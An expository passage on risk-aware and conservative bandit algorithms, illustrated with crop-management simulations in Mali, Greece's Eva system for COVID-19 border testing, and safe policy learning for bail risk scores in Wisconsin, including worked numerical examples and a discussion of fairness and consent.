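where T is the number of decisions and K measures how much that practice's yields would have to change for its CVaR to match the best one. Here too, no algorithm that performs well on every such problem can do better as T grows, but the limit is too loose for short runs. A companion algorithm has the same guarantee for yields that take only a few values, like those of A and B. At the 20% level, the formula allows more recommendations of B than there are seasons until about the 80th.

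### Planting dates in a crop model

Baudry and colleagues tested the algorithm on DSSAT (Decision Support System for Agrotechnology Transfer), a crop model that agronomists have developed for more than 30 years. It simulates the weather, the soil and the growth of 42 crops. The test used maize on shallow, sandy soil with four possible planting dates. The researchers first simulated a million harvests for each date, with yields in kilograms per hectare.

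| Planting date (day of the year) | Average yield | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 3,016 | 448 | 0 |
| 72 | 3,273 | 627 | 46 |
| 87 | 3,629 | 1,059 | 287 |
| 102 | 3,586 | 1,515 | 538 |

Planting on day 87 gives the highest average yield. Planting on day 102 yields only 43 kg (about 1%) less on average but 456 kg more in the worst fifth of seasons, so a farmer who compared only averages would give up a great deal of protection.

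The algorithms then had to find the best date by trying different dates. After 10,000 decisions at the 20% level, B-CVTS had a total regret of 202 tonnes per hectare, while two algorithms based on upper confidence bounds had 1,024 and 4,867. B-CVTS also did best at the 5% and 80% levels. Choosing dates at random would have had a regret of about 6,000, so the weakest algorithm had learned little in 10,000 simulated seasons. Even B-CVTS had as much regret as about 335 random choices. No single farmer has that many seasons, so farmers would have to pool their results.

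### Five hundred virtual farmers

*Non-Parametric Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Baudry, 2022) describes how such a group could work. Volunteers all receive their recommendations at the start of each season, and the algorithm learns from all their harvests together at the end. This approach, called a *batch* bandit, collects data faster, but no farmer in a batch can benefit from the others' results until the next season.

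In *A new adaptive identification strategy of best crop management with farmers*, Gautron, Baudry and colleagues simulated 500 maize farmers in Koutiala, southern Mali. Each year, between 250 and 350 of them volunteered to test one of ten ways of applying nitrogen fertiliser. The practices differed in timing and in total amount, which ranged from 70 to 180 kg of nitrogen per hectare. The researchers treated the region's seven soil types as separate problems, because a practice that suits one soil may fail on another. They ran the 20-year simulation 960 times.

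The reward was the *yield excess*,

yield − yield without fertiliser − 15 × kilograms of nitrogen used.

Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa gain an average of about 15 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen, so a positive yield excess means a better return than that. If 60 kg of nitrogen adds 1,500 kg of grain, the yield excess is 1,500 − (15 × 60) = 600 kg. The measure excludes fertiliser and grain prices, which change from year to year and would make the best practice much harder to find.

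Gautron and colleagues compared a batch version of B-CVTS with the usual farm trial, in which equal numbers of farmers test each practice for a fixed number of years and then all switch to the best one. In all the strategies, a practice's score was the average of its worst 30% of results.

| Strategy | Yield excess in the worst 30% of results, first four years (kg/ha) | Total regret per farmer over 20 years (kg/ha) |
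|---|---|---|
| Batch bandit | 318 | 2,400 |
| Equal testing for three years | 168 | 3,385 |
| Equal testing for five years | 74 | 3,701 |

The bandit reduced regret by 29% and 35%, mostly because it moved farmers away from poor practices after the first season. It assigned practices at random in the first season, when it had no data. On the soil type with the second most farmers, it assigned the best practice 50% of the time over the 20 years, compared with 31% under five years of equal testing. On another soil, where three practices were almost equally good, it assigned the best one 27% of the time, compared with 26% under equal testing.

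The bandit's advantage depends on giving extra weight to bad results. When the researchers judged practices by their plain average, equal testing for three years did best, and the bandit only matched equal testing for five years. Nobody could have known beforehand that three years was the right length, but a simple trial was at least as good as the bandit for farmers who did not need to worry about risk.

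Even when average regret is low, a few farmers could repeatedly be given bad practices. An earlier version of the study, *Towards an efficient and risk aware strategy for guiding farmers* (2022), describes a rule that gives the most promising practices to the farmers who have had the worst results so far. With the bandit, almost no farmer's regret exceeded 7.5 tonnes per hectare over 20 years, while more farmers had large losses under equal testing.

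### One drought for everyone

A crop model can simulate 100,000 seasons of a practice in the time a farmer needs for one. Researchers can use it to rule out hopeless practices and find programming errors before anyone plants a seed. The Mali study used gym-DSSAT, a modified version of the model that lets an algorithm read the state of the simulated crop every day and decide whether to add fertiliser. According to *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2022), earlier crop simulators for reinforcement learning included too little detail about the plants and their surroundings.

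Researchers can also fit DSSAT closely to a single farm. *NDRL* (2025) reports cotton yield errors of 5.0% in 2023 and 2.7% in 2024 on a farm in Xinjiang, China. Two seasons are too few to test whether the model correctly predicts the rare crop failures that CVaR depends on.

The simulated Malian farms had no pests, diseases or weeds, and every farmer followed the advice exactly. The climate stayed the same for 20 years. With 70 kg of nitrogen, average yields ranged from 2.6 to 3.2 tonnes per hectare depending on the soil. In 86 real trials in the region that used 80 kg and a local maize variety, the middle half of yields ran from 1.2 to 3.1 tonnes. Gautron and colleagues conclude that the simulations were reliable, but the simulated averages lie at the top of that range, so real farmers may have more bad seasons than the model predicts.

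The most serious simplification is that each virtual farmer had separate weather, when a real drought can hit a whole region. Suppose A and B give their low yields in drought years, which come one year in five. If 300 farmers have independent weather, about 60 have a drought in the first season, and their harvests immediately show that B does badly in droughts. If they share the weather, there is a 51% chance of no drought in the first three years. B would look better than A in each of those years, the algorithm would move most of the group to B, and the first drought would ruin most of their harvests.

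*Group-sequential contextual and geospatial reinforcement learning* (Maillard, 2025) describes this problem and calls for strategies that keep neighbouring fields from all using the same practice. The best guarantees such strategies could offer are not yet known.

No published trial by late 2026 seems to have used a CVaR bandit to advise real farmers. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) comes closer to a field trial by replaying real maize trials from the US Midwest between 2014 and 2016. Because those trials had tested several nitrogen rates side by side, a bandit could choose one rate and then receive the yield that rate had produced. This avoids errors in a crop model, but no farmer acted on the advice. Gautron and colleagues say their own method needs testing in as many real situations as possible, because a single trial could succeed or fail by luck,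 and they acknowledge this would be expensive.

### A loss budget measured against usual practice

The regret in the Mali study compares farmers with the best available practice, so it does not show whether they would have done better by ignoring the advice. *Conservative bandits* directly limit losses relative to a baseline such as ignoring the advice. They must do so throughout learning, whereas the insulin method described earlier tests a new policy against the baseline before adopting it.

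Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require that after every round t, with high probability,

total average reward of the chosen actions ≥ (1 − c) × t × average reward of the usual action,

where c is the share the user is willing to lose. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the action that an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule would try. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the total if it took that action. If the estimate stays above the limit, it goes ahead, and otherwise it takes the usual action.

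Suppose A is a farmer's usual practice, with a known average yield of 1.9 tonnes, and the farmer accepts a loss of 10%. The required total then grows by 1.71 tonnes each season, so each season of A adds 0.19 tonnes to a budget for experiments. Nobody has tried the alternative, B, so the pessimistic estimate of its yield is zero.

| Season | Practice | Pessimistic total (tonnes) | Required total | Budget left |
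|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.90 | 1.71 | 0.19 |
| 2 | A | 3.80 | 3.42 | 0.38 |
| 9 | A | 17.10 | 15.39 | 1.71 |
| 10 | B | 17.10 | 17.10 | 0 |
| 11 | A | 19.00 | 18.81 | 0.19 |

The farmer can first try B in the tenth season. One harvest is little evidence of B's average yield, so the pessimistic estimate stays near zero and the farmer may have to wait another nine years before the next trial. If the farmer accepted a loss of 30%, the first trial could come in the fourth season. Even with the 10% limit, the farmer could try B in the fifth season if agronomists could guarantee that it averages at least 1 tonne.

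Wu and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the limit adds at most an amount proportional to

number of alternatives / (c × average reward of the usual action)

to the worst-case regret. Halving the accepted loss therefore doubles this extra cost. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a cost of this order in the worst case. The exact bound is loose. In one of their simulated problems, the usual action pays 0.5 on average, the best pays 0.6 and c is 10%. After 10,000 rounds, the bound allows more than 5,000 in extra regret, although never exploring at all would cost only 1,000. In the simulations, the algorithm eventually did nearly as well as one without a limit.

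A limit on the running total lets nine normal harvests offset a failed tenth, so it suits a company with cash reserves better than a family living from harvest to harvest. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) studies a stricter rule that requires the expected reward to reach the chosen share of the baseline in every round. Farmers can already meet such a rule by trying new practices on small plots, as Gautron and colleagues say they typically do. Planting a tenth of the field with B risks at most a tenth of the expected harvest and gives a result every year instead of one year in ten.

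Neither rule protects against bad seasons, because both limit the loss in average yield. B has a higher average than A, so once the algorithm has enough data it would switch to B for good and satisfy the limit every year, including years when the farmer harvests 0.2 tonnes. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the learner actually receives. This would count a failed harvest in full, but good years could still offset it. For future work, Baudry and colleagues suggest maximising average yield among practices whose CVaR is high enough.

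### Who sets the risk level

The better practice can depend on α. A has the higher CVaR when α is below about 63%, and B does above that, so a farmer who cares about the worst 20% of seasons should choose A. Baudry and colleagues suggest an α of 20% or less for a smallholder worried about food and about 80% for a farmer who sells the crop. In the Mali study, the researchers chose 30% for everyone, though they write that farmers should help set the goal.

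Farmers may also want different things from a trial. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026), which studies farm experiments that avoid doing worse than the default practice, notes that one farmer may value stable yields most and another may care about saving water. Farmers who differ only in how much risk they accept can still pool their data, because an algorithm can calculate CVaR at any risk level from the same harvest records.

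A low α protects better against disaster but leaves less evidence to learn from. Twenty seasons of one practice contain four in the worst 20% and only one in the worst 5%. If B fails in one season out of five, there is a 33% chance that five trials include no failure, and its estimated CVaR would then be 2.6 tonnes, as if B never failed. Groups of farmers help less than their size suggests. On the rarest soil in the Mali study, about 12 farmers volunteered each season, so five years of testing every practice equally would give about six results per practice, with only two in the worst 30%. The regret bounds of earlier CVaR algorithms grow with 1/α², so moving from the 20% to the 5% level makes them 16 times as large.

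CVaR also doesn't account for how much food a family needs. If a family needs 1 tonne, an average of 1 tonne over the worst fifth of seasons could mean just enough in each of those seasons, or 2 tonnes in half of them and nothing in the rest. Families would probably find it easier to say how much grain they need than to choose a value of α.

Scool, a research team in Lille that helped develop these algorithms, is applying similar ideas to patients who have had bariatric surgery, an operation for severe obesity. Preux explains in *Bandits improve patients follow-up* that these patients all now receive the same follow-up, although their doctors believe a personal schedule would suit them better. The project, BIP-UP, treats the choice of follow-up as a contextual bandit problem with scarce data and attention to risk. It uses records that Lille's university hospital has collected over 15 years,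 and has €527,089 in French public funding for 48 months from December 2022. The medical team is to evaluate the software on its own patients.

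## Border testing in Greece and bail risk scores in the United States

Travellers at a border and people under arrest have to accept what officials decide, whereas a farmer can ignore an algorithm's advice. In the summer of 2020, Greece used an algorithm called Eva to choose which travellers to test for coronavirus. Some of the tests were reserved for groups on which there was little data, to gather more information about them. A risk score used in Wisconsin bail hearings instead applies the same fixed rule to everyone, so its records never show what would have happened under a different rule.

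### Five thousand tests a day

Eva, a system for choosing which travellers to test for COVID-19, ran at all 40 of Greece's points of entry from 6 August to 1 November 2020. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes its design and results. In August and September, about 42,000 households a day registered to enter the country, and Greece could test about 17% of those that arrived. About 2 in 1,000 travellers were infected, so random testing at the average rate of 5,300 tests a day would have found about 11 infections a day.

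Laboratories took up to 48 hours to return a result, and Eva had to choose all of a day's tests before the day began. Infection rates could also jump within days, so Eva used only results from the previous 16 days. A simulator could not replace testing real travellers, because it would have needed the infection rates that the tests were meant to measure. Henderson and colleagues doubt more generally that simulations of public policy are accurate enough to train algorithms for real use.

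Eva is a contextual bandit, though its designers call it reinforcement learning. Each action is a test of a traveller from a particular group, and the reward is 1 if the test finds an infection.

### Borrowing strength between countries

Every household had to fill in a form at least 24 hours before arrival. The form asked for the household's country and region, and the age and sex of the person who completed it. Eva first grouped travellers by country. Once a week, it ran a LASSO regression, which keeps only the most informative variables, on the latest two weeks of results. If people from a particular region had clearly more infections than expected from their country's rate, Eva made that region a separate group. Age and sex never proved useful, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole household.

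The obvious estimate of a group's infection rate, the share of its tests that came back positive, is nearly useless for small groups when infection is this rare. On 1 September, averaged across all countries, these raw rates were further from the true rates than an estimate of zero for every country.

Eva used *empirical Bayes* instead, which estimates the prior from the data. It assumes that countries with the same travel status have similar infection rates. For each status it calculated a prior with two parameters, α and β, and estimated a group's infection rate as

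(α + positive tests) / (α + β + all tests).

The sum α + β acts like a number of imaginary tests added to every group's results. Eva set it to

α + β = m(1 − m)/v − 1, with α = m(α + β),

where m is the average infection rate among these groups and v is the variance of their true rates, after removing the variation due to chance.

Suppose the average rate is 0.2% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Then α + β is about 500 and α is about 1. A small country with one positive result in 50 tests has a raw rate of 2%, but its estimate is (1 + 1)/(500 + 50), or 0.36%. A large country with 100 positives in 5,000 tests has the same raw rate, but its estimate is 1.84%. The small country's estimate stays near the average until it has enough results of its own.

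### An index that values uncertainty

If Eva had always tested the groups with the highest estimates, it would soon have had no recent data on the others and could have missed a sudden outbreak among them. It therefore ranked groups by an *optimistic Gittins index*, which solves

index = estimated rate + γ/(1 − γ) × E[max(true rate − index, 0)].

The last term is large when the true rate could be much higher than the estimate. The discount factor γ sets how much future discoveries count. (The equation in the 2021 preprint has one probability the wrong way round, which this version corrects.)

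Two groups could have the same estimated rate of 0.4%, with one estimate based on the equivalent of 5,000 tests and the other on 500. If γ is 0.9, the index is 0.49% for the first group and 0.70% for the second, so Eva would test the second group first. It would also test that group before a well-measured one with an estimated rate of 0.5%, whose index is about 0.60%.

With the index alone, the group at the top of the list would keep receiving tests until the laboratories reported, because nothing would change before then. Eva therefore updated α and β as soon as it assigned a test, by adding the result it expected on average. For a group with an estimated rate of 0.4%, each pending test added 0.004 to α and 0.996 to β. This leaves the estimate at 0.4% but reduces the uncertainty. After 500 pending tests, the second group's index would fall from 0.70% to 0.60%, and other groups would be tested.

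Eva's designers also guarded against overconfident estimates by multiplying α and β each day by a number between 0.1 and 0.5, which increased the uncertainty about every group's rate. They adjusted this number so that each group with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every two weeks, which they considered roughly enough to tell a rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1% with high probability. That seems optimistic, because if officials treated two or more positives in 500 tests as a warning, they would miss 29% of groups with a rate of 0.5% and raise a false alarm for 9% of those with a rate of 0.1%.

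Each airport, seaport and land crossing had its own limit on tests. When Eva picked a group to test, it used the port with the most tests left, to save tests at small ports for rare groups that arrived only there.

About 40% of the tests went to travellers whom a purely greedy rule would not have chosen. By Eva's own estimates, the infection rate among the people it tested was about 20% lower than under the greedy rule. Exploration therefore meant missing more infected travellers in the short term, and the people in Greece who met them bore the risk.

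### More infections found

To judge Eva, its designers used importance sampling to estimate how many infections other ways of choosing travellers would have found. The sepsis researchers used the same method, but conditions were much better here because each traveller faced one decision instead of a long series, and Eva picked people at random within each group. If Eva tested 40% of a group and found eight infections, a rule that tested 20% of the group would have found about four. Border staff also tested 0.6% of arrivals on their own judgement, but the designers excluded them from the comparison.

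The table shows how many infections each alternative would have found, as a share of those Eva found. The last three rules test travellers in proportion to published figures for their home country.

| Alternative | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54% | 73% |
| Cases per person | 69% | 92% |
| Deaths per person | 73% | 89% |
| Share of tests positive | 80% | 87% |

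In the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have, with a 95% range of about 1.4 to 2.7. It found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as the three rules based on public figures would have. In October, the differences between Eva and these three rules were small enough to be due to chance. Fewer people were travelling by then, so Greece could test 31% of them instead of 18%, and choosing whom to test matters less when a larger share of travellers can be tested.

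The comparison has several weaknesses. Many people filled in the form and never came, so the designers had to estimate how many travellers arrived. They also left out the cases with the most extreme weights, where the alternative would have tested far more of a group than Eva did. This probably favours Eva, because an alternative has its best chance of beating Eva in those cases. The public figures included later corrections that officials would not have had at the time, which favours the alternatives.

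Eva's designers did not estimate how many infections a greedy rule would have found if it had used Eva's own test results. The comparison therefore shows the value of fresh data on travellers, but not how much of the gain came from exploring. It also counts infections found at the border, not illness prevented inside Greece.

Eva still missed most infected travellers. Assuming that random testing of 18% of arrivals would have found 18% of infections, Eva found about a third of infections in the peak season. Exemplars in Global Health puts the share at about 40%.

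Officials also used Eva's estimates when deciding which countries to "grey-list", requiring travellers from those countries to show a negative test before arrival. Grey-listing cut arrivals from a country by about 39%, so the government left the decision to officials. Bastani and colleagues estimate that early grey-listing kept out additional infected travellers, equal in number to 6.7% of those caught using Eva in the peak season. They assume that without Eva, Greece would have grey-listed the same countries nine days later, the most common delay they found between infections among travellers and published case numbers.

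They also found that models using public figures were hardly better than chance at predicting whether a country's travellers had an infection rate above 0.5%. However, they used Eva's estimates as the true rates in this test. Those estimates were uncertain, and errors in them would make any prediction look worse. Kimon Drakopoulos, one of Eva's designers, told MIT LIDS in *How AI with MIT Roots Guided Greece’s Covid Testing* that anyone relying on public data is "already too late".

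### A score with no exceptions

At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. The judge may receive a Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on the person's age and criminal history. One part flags the person as at risk of committing a violent crime if their points total four or more.

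Everyone with four points gets the flag, and nobody with three does. The records therefore contain no one with four points and no flag, so they cannot directly show whether the threshold is in the right place. Importance sampling would have to divide by a probability of zero. A method such as SPIBB, which keeps current practice wherever an alternative has too few records, would always leave the threshold where it is.

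*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai, 2025) instead uses *partial identification*, which means working out the range of values the missing outcome could take, given the data and stated assumptions.

Suppose the records show the following numbers of new violent crimes per 100 people. Assume that, without a flag, this number changes by at most three for each extra point.

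| Points | Flag now | Crimes under the current rule | Crimes without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 6 | 6 (observed) |
| 4 | Yes | 7 | between 3 and 9 |
| 5 | Yes | 8 | between 0 and 12 |

A flag also does harm, because it can lead a judge to jail someone who would have harmed nobody. Suppose one violent crime is as bad as C flags. For 100 people with four points, the total harm, measured in flags, is 7C + 100 under the current rule and at most 9C without the flags. Removing the flags is better even in the worst case if 9C < 7C + 100, which means C is below 50. For people with five points, who are further from the unflagged records, C must be below 25.

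In general, the method chooses the policy π that maximises

minimum over all possible outcomes of [value of π − value of the current rule],

where "possible" means consistent with the data and the assumptions. The current rule is always one of the candidates, and its difference from itself is zero. So the chosen policy can't be worse than the current rule in any of the possible worlds, and if every change might do harm, the method changes nothing. With limited data, the ranges must also allow for chance, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

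The result depends on the assumed limit on how fast the crime rate can change. If the limit were one crime per point instead of three, the worst case for people with four points would be seven crimes, the same as now, and removing their flags would be right whatever C is. As with SafeOpt, it's impossible to tell from the records which limit is correct. But unlike a clinician, a court that never varies its rule can't test the next setting.

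### How much change the data supported

The preprint *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) applies the method to the real score. As in the example, whether a higher threshold can be shown to be safe depends on how much worse a violent crime is considered to be than a flag. A flag is only a warning to the judge, so many people would consider the crime far worse, and anyone who does should keep the current rule.

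When the calculation also took the judges' decisions into account, the method found no change that could be shown to be safe. It also did not change the table that turns the other risk scores into a bail recommendation. These results show that years of applying a rule without exceptions can leave too little evidence to improve it, not that the current rules are good.

This guarantee, like those for insulin dosing, covers only an average, so a new threshold could meet it and still make things worse for one ethnic group or for young people.

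A randomised trial in Dane County varied whether the judge received the assessment, to test whether the scores helped judges. It did not change the scoring rule. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) count a decision as correct if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would otherwise commit a crime, or releases someone who would not. Correctness is hard to measure because nobody knows what the people who faced cash bail would have done if the judge had released them without it.

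Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose judges see the score in 1,000 randomly chosen hearings and don't see it in another 1,000. Without the score, they release 700 people, 100 of whom commit a new crime. With it, they release 670, of whom 90 do. Judges with the score therefore release 10 fewer people who go on to commit a crime, but also 20 fewer who don't (580 instead of 600). Because the two groups are alike on average, each contains about the same number of people who would not commit a crime if released. About 20 more of these people therefore face cash bail unnecessarily when judges see the score, and the score leads to about 10 more mistakes overall.

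In the real trial, giving judges the assessment did not make their cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing judges with the score would have made the decisions less accurate. The comparison with the score alone again needed ranges, because the score would have released some people from whom judges had required cash bail. If the score doesn't help judges, changing its threshold may not help much either.

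### Who bears the errors

A healthy traveller whom Eva selected for testing had a swab and had to self-isolate for a day or two until the result came. This burden was small enough for Greece to impose it on thousands of healthy people a day, some of them mainly to gather information. When Eva missed an infected traveller, the people who might catch the infection had no part in the decision and would probably never learn its source.

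A judge who requires cash bail unnecessarily can put someone in jail and perhaps cause them to lose their job. This error is almost impossible to see, because a person in jail cannot show that they would have stayed out of trouble. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, there is a victim and the mistake is obvious to everyone. Officials who learn only from visible mistakes will therefore tend to become stricter.

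A court could collect the missing evidence by removing the flag at random from some people with four or five points. This would be a small change if judges mostly ignore the flag. If the flag does influence them, the experiment would affect who goes to jail and who becomes a victim of crime, and neither group could refuse to take part.

Eva and bail risk scores raise different fairness problems. Eva treated travellers differently depending on where they came from, so those from some countries had to isolate more often. But testing a group more did not by itself raise its estimated infection rate, which depended on the share of positive tests. More policing does raise bail risk scores, because people build up longer records for the same behaviour where police make more arrests, and the scores rise with those records.

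### Consent and the duty to give reasons

Greece collected the forms "with consent", according to Bastani and colleagues, but nobody could enter without filling one in. This is much weaker than consent in a clinical trial, where a patient can refuse and still receive ordinary care. The more important legal basis was the provision in European data protection law for tasks in the public interest. The designers tried to limit the intrusion by collecting little data. They left out occupation, for example, although it might have helped to predict infection. The government held the personal data, and the researchers had no access to them.

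Public bodies often also have to explain their decisions. Henderson and colleagues cite a 1983 US Supreme Court ruling on whether an agency considered the relevant factors and reached a reasoned decision. It is unclear whether an agency could justify a decision about someone by saying it wanted to learn more about people like them.

Eva's designers had to justify exploration to Greek officials, who could easily see tests of apparently low-risk groups as wasteful. They chose the Gittins index partly because it gives each group one fixed number that combines its estimated risk with the uncertainty in that estimate. They could then show officials that a group with few results might be much riskier than it looked. Thompson sampling would have ranked groups using random draws, which are harder to defend. Eva still chose individuals within a group at random, so the designers could explain why a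 group was tested but not why one member was picked over another.

The bail score is easier to explain because anyone can add up the points. The points show how a person got the flag, but they do not justify setting the threshold at four, and the fixed rule prevents the court from gathering evidence on whether four is the right threshold.

### Why advertising methods need rebuilding

According to Medical Xpress (2021), some of Eva's main ideas resemble those that digital advertisers use. But Eva's designers had to change the standard methods substantially, which fits Henderson and colleagues' warning about the "advertisement fallacy". An advertiser usually learns within moments whether someone clicked, and can show the next person something else. Eva had to allow for late results, daily batches, fast-changing conditions and separate limits at each port.

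Other agencies face harder versions of these problems. Eva's delay was never more than about two days, but anti-corruption audits of local governments in Brazil can take years, so the agency must choose each year's audits before it knows the results of earlier ones. The delay probably also depends on the size of the local government. If so, an algorithm that learned only from finished audits would have the most data on the places that are quickest to audit.

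Agencies also need to know how common a problem is, as well as where to find it. The US tax authority audits at most about 1% of individual returns a year. It wants to recover as much money as possible, but it must also estimate how much tax people fail to pay overall. Henderson and colleagues suggest minimising

regret + a × (total error in the yearly estimates),

where a sets how much the estimates matter. A larger a leads to more audits of people who look honest. Eva had a similar pair of goals, since officials used its estimates to set travel rules.

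The reward may also be unreliable. Health inspections are far less consistent than laboratory tests for a virus. Two inspectors can give the same restaurant very different scores, so an algorithm that looks for violations may learn to send inspections wherever the inspectors are strictest.

Henderson and colleagues nevertheless see a case for careful exploration in government, because agencies already make such trade-offs informally and some randomness in their choices can reveal harm that a fixed rule would hide. Few agencies have tried it with learning algorithms. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a 2025 review, found that only a few studies had solved large problems in practice. It highlighted Eva as a nationwide deployment, and found no case in which a government based measures such as lockdowns or travel restrictions on reinforcement learning alone.
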